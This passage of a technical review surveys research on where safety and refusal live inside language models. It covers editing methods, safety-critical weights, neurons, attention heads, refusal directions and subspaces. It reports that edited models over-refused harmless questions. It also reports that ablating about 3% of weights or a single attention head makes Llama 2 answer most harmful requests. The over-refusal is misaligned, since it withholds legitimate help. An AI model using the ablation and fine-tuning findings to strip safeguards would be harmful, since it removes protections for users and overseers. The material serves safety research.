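When the passage supports the alternative answer, a high score means the model follows the passage, and a low score means it answers from memory. The scores normally vary a lot between facts. This can be useful, because a model should be less likely to adopt a false claim when its own answer is probably correct.

The table gives the results after 1,000 edits. The last column measures how much worse the model became at being confident only when it was right:

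| | MMLU | Perplexity | Change in the spread of trust scores | Increase in confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Random change of the same size as the LoRA edits | 62.50% | 9.9 | −2% | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautiously tuned | 62.75% | 29.0 | −36% | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | −38% | 0.102 |

With the cautious version of LoRA, the MMLU score did not change, but the spread of the trust scores shrank by 36%. A smaller spread alone could be harmless, but the last column shows that the model also ranked its decisions in a different order of confidence. The error rate among the quarter of decisions it was most confident in rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

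LoRA made the model less likely to accept the document on the typical fact, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept the document. Both methods made it worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones, which an average trust score could have hidden.

The LoRA result is weaker evidence about direct weight modification than the MEMIT result, because LoRA trains the model further instead of computing an edit. The LoRA model's perplexity also tripled, though its MMLU score didn't change. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests the test had only 400 questions.

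Anand checked whether general damage could explain the results. Random noise strong enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.25% and raise perplexity to 26.0 increased the confidence error by 0.088, less than either editing method. The size of the damage to general ability therefore doesn't account for the harm. The direction of a weight change seems to matter more than its size, as with task vectors and rounding errors.

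The harm from MEMIT also came from several layers together. MEMIT changed five layers, and applying its change to any one alone had almost no effect on the spread. Leaving out any one layer removed about half the effect. A researcher who tested each layer only on its own would have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered.

In a more realistic test, the model answered questions using three retrieved documents: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. Everyday use is easier, because most documents won't conflict. But the drop is a safety problem for a company that edits its chatbot and also lets it read web pages, where an attacker could plant false information.

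None of this shows that the edited models would refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusal also requires a model to treat similar-looking prompts differently, so editing could weaken it in the same way, starting with borderline requests. Testing this would require comparing how often the model refuses matched harmful and harmless requests before and after a long series of edits.

### Editing a model to make it safer

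Some researchers have tried to use editing to improve safety. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DINM, a method that needs only one adversarial prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply. DINM runs both replies through the model and picks the layer where their activations differ most. It then adjusts the second feed-forward matrix in that layer over several training steps to make the safe reply more likely, with a penalty for changing the answer to a harmless request. This makes DINM closer to a very short, narrow training run than to the single calculation in ROME.

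The researchers tested whether one such edit also protected the model against other harmful questions and other jailbreaks. DINM adds a short instruction to the end of every prompt as well, telling the model to answer reasonable requests correctly. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, and their figures give these average shares of safe replies:

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B base model |
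|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Added instruction only | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Edit only | 77.7% | 75.7% |
| Edit and instruction | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| Edit to a randomly chosen layer, with the instruction | 76.0% | 67.2% |

The full method roughly doubled the share of safe replies in both models. The added instruction achieved about half of that gain without any edit to the weights. The choice of layer also mattered, since in Mistral, editing a random layer gave a worse result than using only the instruction.

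The edits made both models worse at summarizing text and answering general knowledge questions, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 53.4% for Llama 2 and from 51.2% to 47.5% for Mistral. Wang and colleagues also found that edited models sometimes refused to answer harmless questions. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, they tended to apologize and say they had no opinions or biases. Editing with one example of a safe reply had apparently led them to give similar replies where no refusal was needed.

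The edited models also tended to repeat themselves. An automatic classifier judged whether each reply was safe, and it may have counted repetitive replies as safe, so some of the measured improvement could reflect lost ability.

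## Does safety depend on a small part of the weights?

In some models it does, in that removing a small set of weights is enough to end refusals. In the best-known case, Llama 2's chat models answered most harmful requests after losing less than 3% of their weights. This does not establish that safety training is stored in those weights, and several experiments provide evidence against that claim.

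### Finding weights that matter only for safety

A weight that a model needs for refusing may also be one it needs for writing sentences. Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Each score estimates how much the model's predictions of those replies would change if the weight were zero. The researchers then looked for weights that scored high for safety but not for general ability. Here is an invented example:

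| | Safety score | Ability score | Matters for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 9 | 8 | Both |
| Weight B | 8 | 1 | Mainly safety |
| Weight C | 1 | 9 | Mainly ability |
| Weight D | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Ranking weights by safety score alone would select A first, but removing A would damage the whole model because its general abilities also depend on A. Excluding the weights that those abilities depend on selects B instead.

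In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing under 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from near zero to above 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tests was 0.58 before the removal and stayed above 0.5. The 13-billion-weight version behaved similarly. In a low-rank version of the experiment, the model answered 71% of plain harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 0.58.

The scores seem to measure something real. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, accuracy stayed largely stable and the model became slightly harder to attack. Removing just 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 0.5.

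A model can score above 0.5 and still have lost much of its ability. Three of the six tests offer two options and three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The original model scored only about 0.2 above that, so it would lose roughly 40% of its advantage over guessing if it fell to 0.5. Some of the successful attacks may also have produced broken text, because the attack success rate came from phrase matching.

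### Two controls that complicate the result

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those the model needs for other tasks. Refusals disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. The weights that matter most for refusal are therefore largely ones the model also needs for other tasks. The 3% excludes those shared weights, so refusal must depend on more than that 3%.

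The second control tested whether protecting the important weights protects safety. The researchers fine-tuned the model on small numbers of harmless examples, which is known to erode refusals, while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores so that training couldn't change them. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then answered:

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
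|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped after ten examples but made little difference after 100 examples, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. The test used 100 requests, so the gap between 94% and 89% could easily be chance.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A simpler explanation may be that training changes the earlier layers, and so changes the input to a frozen weight. A weight of 2 contributes 6 when its input is 3, but only 1 if training reduces that input to 0.5. Chhabra and colleagues found something like this in the medical Llama 2 model they repaired.

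Together, the two kinds of experiment show that refusal in this model requires certain weights, but that keeping those weights intact isn't enough to preserve it.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Refusal may need so few weights because choosing between two options is a simple task. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that a model capable of carrying out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between complying and refusing, and give it a few standard ways to refuse.

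They tested this by removing whole neurons and channels, meaning rows or columns of a weight matrix, instead of single weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they classed 1.3% of these units as mattering only for safety, 13.3% as mattering only for ability and 14.8% as redundant. The other 70.6% contributed to both. Removing the safety-only units had these effects:

| | Llama-2-7B: before | Llama-2-7B: after | Llama-3-8B: before | Llama-3-8B: after |
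|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 58.3% | 56.9% | 61.2% | 57.6% |
| Attack success, with a system prompt | 3% | 19% | 2% | 80% |
| Attack success, without one | 18% | 84% | 29% | 93% |

When given a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), Llama 2 still refused about four-fifths of harmful requests after losing the units that supposedly carried its safety. Either some of its safety training survived elsewhere, or its general ability to follow instructions was enough to produce refusals. The system prompt made much less difference in Llama 3.

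Li and Kim are careful about what their result means. They describe safety as "relying on (not constructed by)" a small set of units.

They are more optimistic than Wei and colleagues about freezing, though in their experiments it only reduced the loss of safety. They froze 7.5% of the units (the safety-only ones and the shared ones most relevant to safety) and then fine-tuned the models on two ordinary instruction datasets. On one test, harmful replies from Llama 2 rose from 2.4% to 18.4% with nothing frozen and to 12.1% with those units frozen. On the same test, freezing prevented 39% and 44% of the increase in Llama 2 on the two datasets, but only 11% and 15% in Llama 3.

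The two freezing experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because Li and Kim's fine-tuning did much less damage to begin with. On AdvBench, Llama 2 answered 5% of harmful requests after training on one dataset and 12% after the other, compared with 94% in the harshest test by Wei and colleagues. In both studies, freezing helped when fine-tuning had done limited damage. Li and Kim also show that training only a few added weights lost more safety than their method did, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing less of the model. Freezing a random 7.5% of the units would test this more directly.

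### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to add safety instead of removing it. Their "neurons" are the intermediate activations inside a feed-forward block. They gave three base models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families ordinary instruction training and then safety training, and picked out the 3–6% of neurons whose activations the safety training had changed most. They then ran each model's version from before safety training, replacing those neurons' activations at every token with the ones from the safety-trained version.

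Chen and colleagues report that this restored over 90% of the safety-trained models' performance. Their scores imply that, by a stricter measure, it restored 81% to 102% of the improvement from safety training on BeaverTails and 71% to 82% on HarmBench. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect. Repeating the training with five different random seeds identified nearly the same neurons.

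This is good evidence that a small set of activations can carry most of the effect of safety training, but weaker evidence about where the training is stored. The copied activations came from a model that had already processed the prompt with all of its weights, so copying them doesn't show which weights were responsible. The researchers also used a training method that could only rescale activations in the feed-forward blocks, so safety training could not change the attention weights.

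The neurons weren't specific to safety either. About 15,000 of the top 20,000 were also among the most important for helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues copied those shared neurons' activations from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety, the second model became more helpful and less safe. The words that the top safety neurons promoted had no obvious connection to harm. One neuron promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and a third closing brackets.

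### Attention heads

The most extreme claim about size is that safety depends on a few attention heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing about 0.006% of the model's weights. Average attack success on three test sets rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna, a chat model trained from the same base, it rose from 27% to 55%. They chose the head separately for each request in this test, but disabling the same head for a whole test set had a similar effect on Llama 2. Disabling most of the other heads made almost no difference. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also argues that safety in current models depends on a small number of heads.

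The result depends heavily on how a head is disabled. Zhou and colleagues' first method stopped a head from selecting which earlier tokens to draw information from, and their second almost silenced its output. The two methods identified mostly different heads as the ten most important. Silencing the heads that the second method ranked highest for a whole test set changed attack success by at most 3 points.

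So the large effect came from a head that was still producing output, but the wrong output. Some of the damage may therefore come from later layers receiving wrong output instead of missing output they depend on. The comparison is inconclusive because the search ranked heads by how much they changed the model's internal representation of harmful requests, and may have missed a head for which removing the output would have mattered more.

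Finding one attention head that a behaviour can't work without doesn't show that the head is sufficient, because the behaviour may need many others too. In the Gemma model studied by Choudhary and colleagues, for instance, refusing required most of the heads.

### Layers

Studies that link safety to particular layers disagree about which ones. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that the early layers distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that alignment teaches the middle layers to connect harmful requests with negative words. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that updating 16 middle layers of a 48-layer Qwen model gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than updating 16 early or late layers. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), safe and unsafe examples separated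 most clearly in layers 15 to 23 of a 26-layer model. The work on refusal circuits described below instead points to the early layers and the last one, with little in between.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because each study measured something different. Harmfulness may be easy to read in one layer, while training has the most effect in a second and a third most directly influences the first word of a refusal. For example, Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat contained enough information to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads that did this best disrupted refusal less precisely than removing the 3% of weights. Information about harm was therefore spread more widely through the model than the weights that refusal depended on.

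### Writing refusal into a small circuit

If refusal depends on a small part of the weights, that part should be the best place to add more of it. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested this by teaching models to refuse one category of request, such as requests for help with crime. They first identified a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour), made up of the feed-forward outputs that did most to make a refusal more likely than a compliant reply. They then trained one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, changing only the circuit's weights, and added the difference between the two copies to the original model. The update changed less than 5% of the weights.

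The update worked well for some categories. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for crime-related requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. After a similar update that could change any of the feed-forward output weights, the model refused 86.0% of crime-related requests but also 15.4% of harmless ones. Across six models and five categories, refusal of harmful requests after the update ranged from 14.2% for health advice to 92.8% for hate speech.

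The most informative test used the wrong components on purpose. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the procedure with the components that had ranked *lowest* for refusal, keeping everything else the same. These are the shares of harmful requests refused:

| | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked | Gemma-3-4B: original | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
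| Crime | 42.2% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 34.8% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| Hate | 61.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 64.6% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Health | 12.2% | 19.0% | 51.4% | 4.6% | 62.6% | 52.2% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 18.8% | 42.6% | 1.0% | 27.2% | 36.8% |
| Sexual | 8.4% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 8.0% | 70.6% | 74.2% |

In Llama, the choice of components clearly mattered, with an average gap of 20 points. In Gemma, the average gap was under 4 points. For health requests, Gemma's lowest-ranked components produced more refusals than its highest-ranked ones, but they also made the model refuse more harmless requests (26.4%, compared with 9.6% for the highest-ranked).

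Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that their search finds components that matter for refusal, and the Llama results support this. But the table also shows that training can put a good deal of refusal into components that had little to do with it before. Being able to train a behaviour into a small set of weights is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour depended on those weights before training. Each setting was trained only once, so small differences between columns are weak evidence of a real effect.

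### One refusal direction or several?

The refusal direction suggests a single weak point, but it is a pattern in activations, so it doesn't imply that few weights are involved. Arditi and colleagues called it both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report that refusal in a model with 320 billion weights was also sensitive to a single-direction edit.

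Later work has found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all control refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basic directions of a two-dimensional refusal cone, then (0.6, 0.8) and every other direction between those two also control refusal.

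The basic directions are perpendicular to one another, but this doesn't make them independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from all the activations. They therefore looked for directions where erasing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several that came close to this and still affected refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. Erasing several together had a larger effect than erasing one, which suggests that they act through partly different mechanisms.

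Having several directions doesn't necessarily make refusal more robust. Erasing one would have little effect if the others served as backups. But if erasing any one of them substantially weakens refusal, then refusal depends on all of them together, and each is another place where it can fail.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model can't do, and questions that treat it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

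Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until they refused nearly everything. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from moral objections to short statements that the request was unclear. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses everything, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

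Erasing the direction for harmful requests, by contrast, nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30–50% of the requests they had other reasons to decline. Joad and colleagues explain both results by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and that particular kinds also have more specialized ones. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without including all the features involved in it.

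*Minionese* (2026) cites further evidence that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppressed the refusal.

### From removal to location

The argument that safety is stored in a small part of the weights can be set out like this:

1. Removing a certain small set of weights stops the model from refusing.
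2. The model keeps most of its other abilities.
3. Removing an equal number of other weights doesn't have this effect.
4. If removing a part ends one behaviour and spares the others, that behaviour is stored in that part.
5. Therefore, safety is stored in the small set of weights.

The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good in Llama 2 chat models, subject to the reservations above about accuracy and broken text. The third is plausible, since most attention heads can fail without affecting refusal. The fourth is false, because a part can be necessary for a function without containing it. For example, removing a fuse stops a machine and leaves everything else in the building running, while removing most other parts of the same size would not stop the machine.

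Suppose 100 weights in a network each detect one sign of a harmful request and add 0.01 to a running signal, and one later weight passes that signal to the layers that produce a refusal. Setting the later weight to zero ends all refusals. Setting any one of the other 100 to zero weakens the signal by 1%, which probably changes nothing. An experiment that removes weights one at a time would therefore pick out the later weight, even though the other 100 do all the detection of harmful requests.

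Removal can also make a part of the model look less important than it is. If two parts can each produce a refusal, removing only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Joad and colleagues cite work on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until the features that normally perform the same function are suppressed. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, repeats its search several times to find such backups. It also replaces each activation with its average on safe requests rather than with zero, because a value that the model never normally encounters can cause errors unrelated to safety.

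If safety training is stored in a set of weights, returning those weights to their values from before safety training should remove most of its effect. Zhou and colleagues tested this for attention by replacing all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's attention weights with those of the base model and leaving the other weights unchanged. The combined model was almost as safe as the original chat model.

Yet disabling a single attention head had made the same chat model answer most harmful requests. Refusal depends on that head, but hardly at all on how safety training changed it. Presumably the head learned to pick out the relevant parts of a request during pretraining, and safety training changed other parts of the model to use what it picks out. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from training before alignment.

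Nobody has reported the same test for the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues isolated. Returning just those weights to their base-model values, and separately putting their safety-trained values into the base model, would show far more about whether they store the safety training than setting them to zero does. The evidence discussed so far also doesn't show whether different sets of harmful requests would pick out the same weights.

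### What follows about fragility

The removal experiments do support the weaker claim that, in at least some safety-trained models, refusal can fail while most other abilities survive. Safety in these models is therefore fragile, regardless of where in the weights it is stored.

This matters for merging, pruning and editing only to the extent that they change these weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million. A random change is unlikely to remove all of them and leave the rest intact, so the 90% figure describes the effect of targeted removal rather than a typical side effect.

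Pruning is the most worrying case in principle, because pruning with general calibration data could delete the kind of weights that Wei and colleagues selected, which matter for refusing but not much for ordinary text. But when Chhabra and Khalili removed half of Llama 2's weights this way, the model still refused plain requests almost as often as before, although it became more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. Either the pruning kept enough of the important weights, or the model could refuse plain requests without them.

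Training can also change how much safety depends on a small part of the weights. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that removing between 0.2% and 3% of neurons can almost eliminate safety, and reports that a different kind of training made four models much less sensitive to such removals. The small safety region in Llama 2 may therefore result more from how Meta trained that model than from anything refusal requires.

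## Is safety spread through the model and entangled with ability?

In the models tested so far, safety is largely spread through the model and entangled with ability. Most searches for a part that serves only safety have found none, or have found somewhat different parts for different sets of harmful requests. The weights that matter most for refusing usually matter for other tasks too. But we would also expect some of these results if the searches were finding a shared core of weights, and none of the results rules out a small set of weights whose removal would stop the model from refusing.

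### Spread, redundant and entangled

Safety is spread through the model if many weights each contribute a little to it. It is redundant if one part of the model can take over when another fails. It is entangled with ability if the same weights serve both.

Safety can have either property without the other. A million weights might each help the model refuse and do nothing else, in which case safety would be spread but not entangled. Or one attention head might be essential both for refusing and for following instructions, in which case safety would be entangled but concentrated in one place.

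Redundancy can make safety look more spread out than it is, because removing one of two interchangeable parts has no effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives an example from earlier work on how a model chooses the name that completes a sentence. When researchers disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, a backup head took over.

How entangled safety is with ability can also depend on training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removing the supposed safety neurons reduced accuracy on harmless tasks much more in the specially trained models than in the originals.

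### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety training acts in its own subspace, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update. They then split this update into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for, and took the leading directions as the candidate safety subspace.

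If U is a matrix with those directions as its columns, any later update splits into two parts:

P = U Uᵀ

part inside the subspace = P × update

part outside the subspace = update − P × update

The share of the update inside the subspace is:

‖P × update‖² / ‖update‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a matrix has one input and two outputs, and the leading direction is (1, 0). An update of (3, 4) then has (3, 0) inside the subspace and (0, 4) outside it, so the share inside is 9/25, or 36%.

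The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update. But the two shares were about the same, and random subspaces with the same number of directions contained just as much of each update.

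Next, they kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and measured what the model had learned. The table compares the leading half of the directions with a random half. Harm scores run from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the arrows show the effect of the full update:

| | Maths accuracy, full update | Leading half | Random half | Harm score, full update | Leading half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
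| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

The leading directions strengthened both useful and harmful learning in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions.

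The leading half's advantage over the random half may be larger for harmful learning than for maths. On average, the leading half kept 47% of the improvement in maths, and the random half kept 33%. For harmfulness, the figures were 54% and 32%. The larger advantage could easily be noise, because the maths scores are rounded to whole points and some of the improvements were small.

In a more practical experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. They then removed the part of the resulting update that was inside the alignment subspace, to see whether this would filter out the harm. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster than with random removal. This is evidence against defences that rely on such projections.

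In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point and refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 6%, whichever directions the researchers kept, so general damage doesn't explain these results. The results were similar when the researchers did the preference training themselves on a Llama model, and when they applied the projection to one layer at a time in a Qwen model.

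### Which updates overlap most?

The leading directions of the alignment update might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the leading directions of the alignment, harmful and maths updates with one another. If the columns of Q and R are the leading directions of two updates, their overlap is:

‖Qᵀ R‖² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Suppose there are ten possible directions, and one update uses directions 1 and 2 while another uses 1 and 3. They share one of their two directions, so the overlap is 0.5. Two pairs of directions chosen at random would have an average overlap of 2/10, or 0.2.

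Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if both acted on a safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

One possible reason is that the maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much larger training run. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers did their own safety training on base models, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update, not with the harmful one.

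However, that safety training was weak. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat model scored 1.74. Because the training taught the model so little about refusing, its update may be a poor guide to where stronger safety training acts.

### What a test of linear subspaces can miss

A small set of scattered weights doesn't have to form a small subspace. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing one weight in each row and each column alters 0.02% of the weights, but the change has full rank. The test by Ponkshe and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that removing a particular 3% of the weights ends refusals.

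The overlap measure could also miss a very small safety subspace. If each update has 100 leading directions, one shared safety direction adds at most 0.01 to the overlap. A single direction can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the refusal direction in activations does.

The projection also limits which outputs an update can change, but not which inputs trigger the change. Suppose one update makes the model apologize when a request is harmful, and another makes it apologize when a maths problem has no solution. Both could change the same outputs, so under this test they would count as acting in the same subspace, although only one concerns safety.

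Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar test on activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the one for maths. The researchers conclude that safety is "not linearly separable", but this doesn't follow. If harmless prompts gave activations near (1, 0) and harmful ones near (3, 0), both would lie on the same line and have an overlap of 1, but a simple rule could still separate them by checking whether the first number was above 2. In Llama 2, the outputs of many attention heads separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly.

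The researchers acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces and accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model. They claim that no subspace carries safety alone and keeps doing so after further training. The experiments support this claim for large subspaces based on the leading directions of an update, but not for every small set of weights or directions.

### Do different harmful requests lead to the same weights?

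Li and colleagues, in their 2026 study of safety regions, tested four published methods of finding such regions in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other models. To check their condition that different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same region, they ran each method on ten datasets and measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions:

overlap = weights in all ten regions / weights in at least one region

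They then excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions, as Wei and colleagues had done, and measured the overlap again. One of the four is the method of Wei and colleagues, which scores single weights either by the estimated effect of removing them (SNIP) or by the Wanda pruning score. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns, and NLSR selects entries in the thin matrices of a low-rank update:

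| | Overlap of ten regions | After excluding general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds for counting a weight as important.

Nine of the ten datasets also came from the same source, which limited their variety. When Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time with SafeNeuron on Llama 3, the last of these nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so it appeared to be stabilizing. When they added the one dataset from a different source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. More varied requests might therefore lower the figures in the table.

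They also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two datasets were in meaning, the more their regions overlapped, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. So these methods partly select weights that respond to the subject of a request. With SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

The fourth method, SafeLayer, searches in two stages for a block of consecutive layers. The first stage finds where the model starts to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second stage finds where the block ends by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

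Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the results of this second stage. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they used keywords and a GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with human labels. In Llama 2, refusals peaked at different layers, from 16 to 29, depending on the dataset. So the layers where harmful requests start to look different may be stable, but it's still uncertain which layers control refusal.

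### How low is an overlap of 0.28?

An overlap of 0.28 sounds low, but it is compatible with a large shared core. Suppose all ten regions are the same size and share 80% of their weights, and the other 20% of each region is unique to it. If each region has size 1, the weights in all ten have size 0.8. The weights in at least one have size 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8. The overlap is therefore:

0.8 / 2.8 = 0.29

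Any two of these regions overlap by 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. The ten-way figure is much lower only because each new region adds its unique weights to the total.

Chance would produce far less overlap. Two random regions each containing 3% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.015, and ten such regions would share practically no weights.

If ten regions of equal size have an overlap of 0.28, the core shared by all ten could be anywhere from about 30% to 80% of each region. The core would be smaller if many of the remaining weights were in several regions but not all ten. For an overlap of 0.72, it would be between 74% and 96%.

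This can't explain the result for NLSR on Mistral. With an overlap of 0.01, all ten regions could share at most 9% of their weights. But NLSR compares entries in thin matrices from separate training runs, and different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product. Two updates could therefore have the same effect on the model even if their largest entries were in different places.

The fall in overlap after excluding general-ability weights is better evidence of entanglement. Suppose two regions share 80 weights and each has 100 unique ones, so their overlap is 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29. If general ability needs half of the shared weights and none of the unique ones, excluding the weights it needs lowers the overlap to 40 / (40 + 200), or 0.17. This is close to the drop from 0.29 to 0.18 for SNIP on Llama-2-7B.

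If general ability had also needed half of the unique weights, the overlap would have stayed at 0.29. The drop in overlap therefore suggests that the weights selected most consistently across datasets are more likely than the others to be needed for other tasks too. In the example, though, the regions still share two-thirds of their remaining weights, so this result does not rule out a core that serves only safety.

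Part of the consistency may come from the scoring. The Wanda score includes a weight's size, which is the same for every dataset. A very large weight can therefore score highly on harmful requests, maths problems and recipes alike. This may be why Wanda's regions overlapped more than SNIP's.

The overlap also doesn't show whether the regions do the same job. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons might take over a region's job if someone froze it, or that a safety region might have no precise boundary. They present their results as a test of how consistent these methods are, not as proof that the methods fail in practice.

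### More stable neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got more stable results with a different method. It trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the activations in a model's feed-forward blocks, then selected the neurons that most strongly indicated harm. Across ten text models, the sets of neurons selected with different classifier random seeds overlapped by 77% on average, ranging from 63% to 90%. Changing the set of harmful prompts gave an average overlap of 90%.

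These figures are for overlap between two sets, so they aren't directly comparable with the ten-way figures. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.77 share about 87% of their neurons. If ten sets all shared that 87% and nothing else, their ten-way overlap would be only 0.40, within the range Li and colleagues found before excluding general-ability weights.

The neurons may also look more stable than they are because both sets of harmful prompts were compared with the same harmless reasoning questions. A neuron that responds to the style of reasoning questions, or to sensitive subjects, could help separate harmful from harmless prompts in both comparisons without having any role in refusal.

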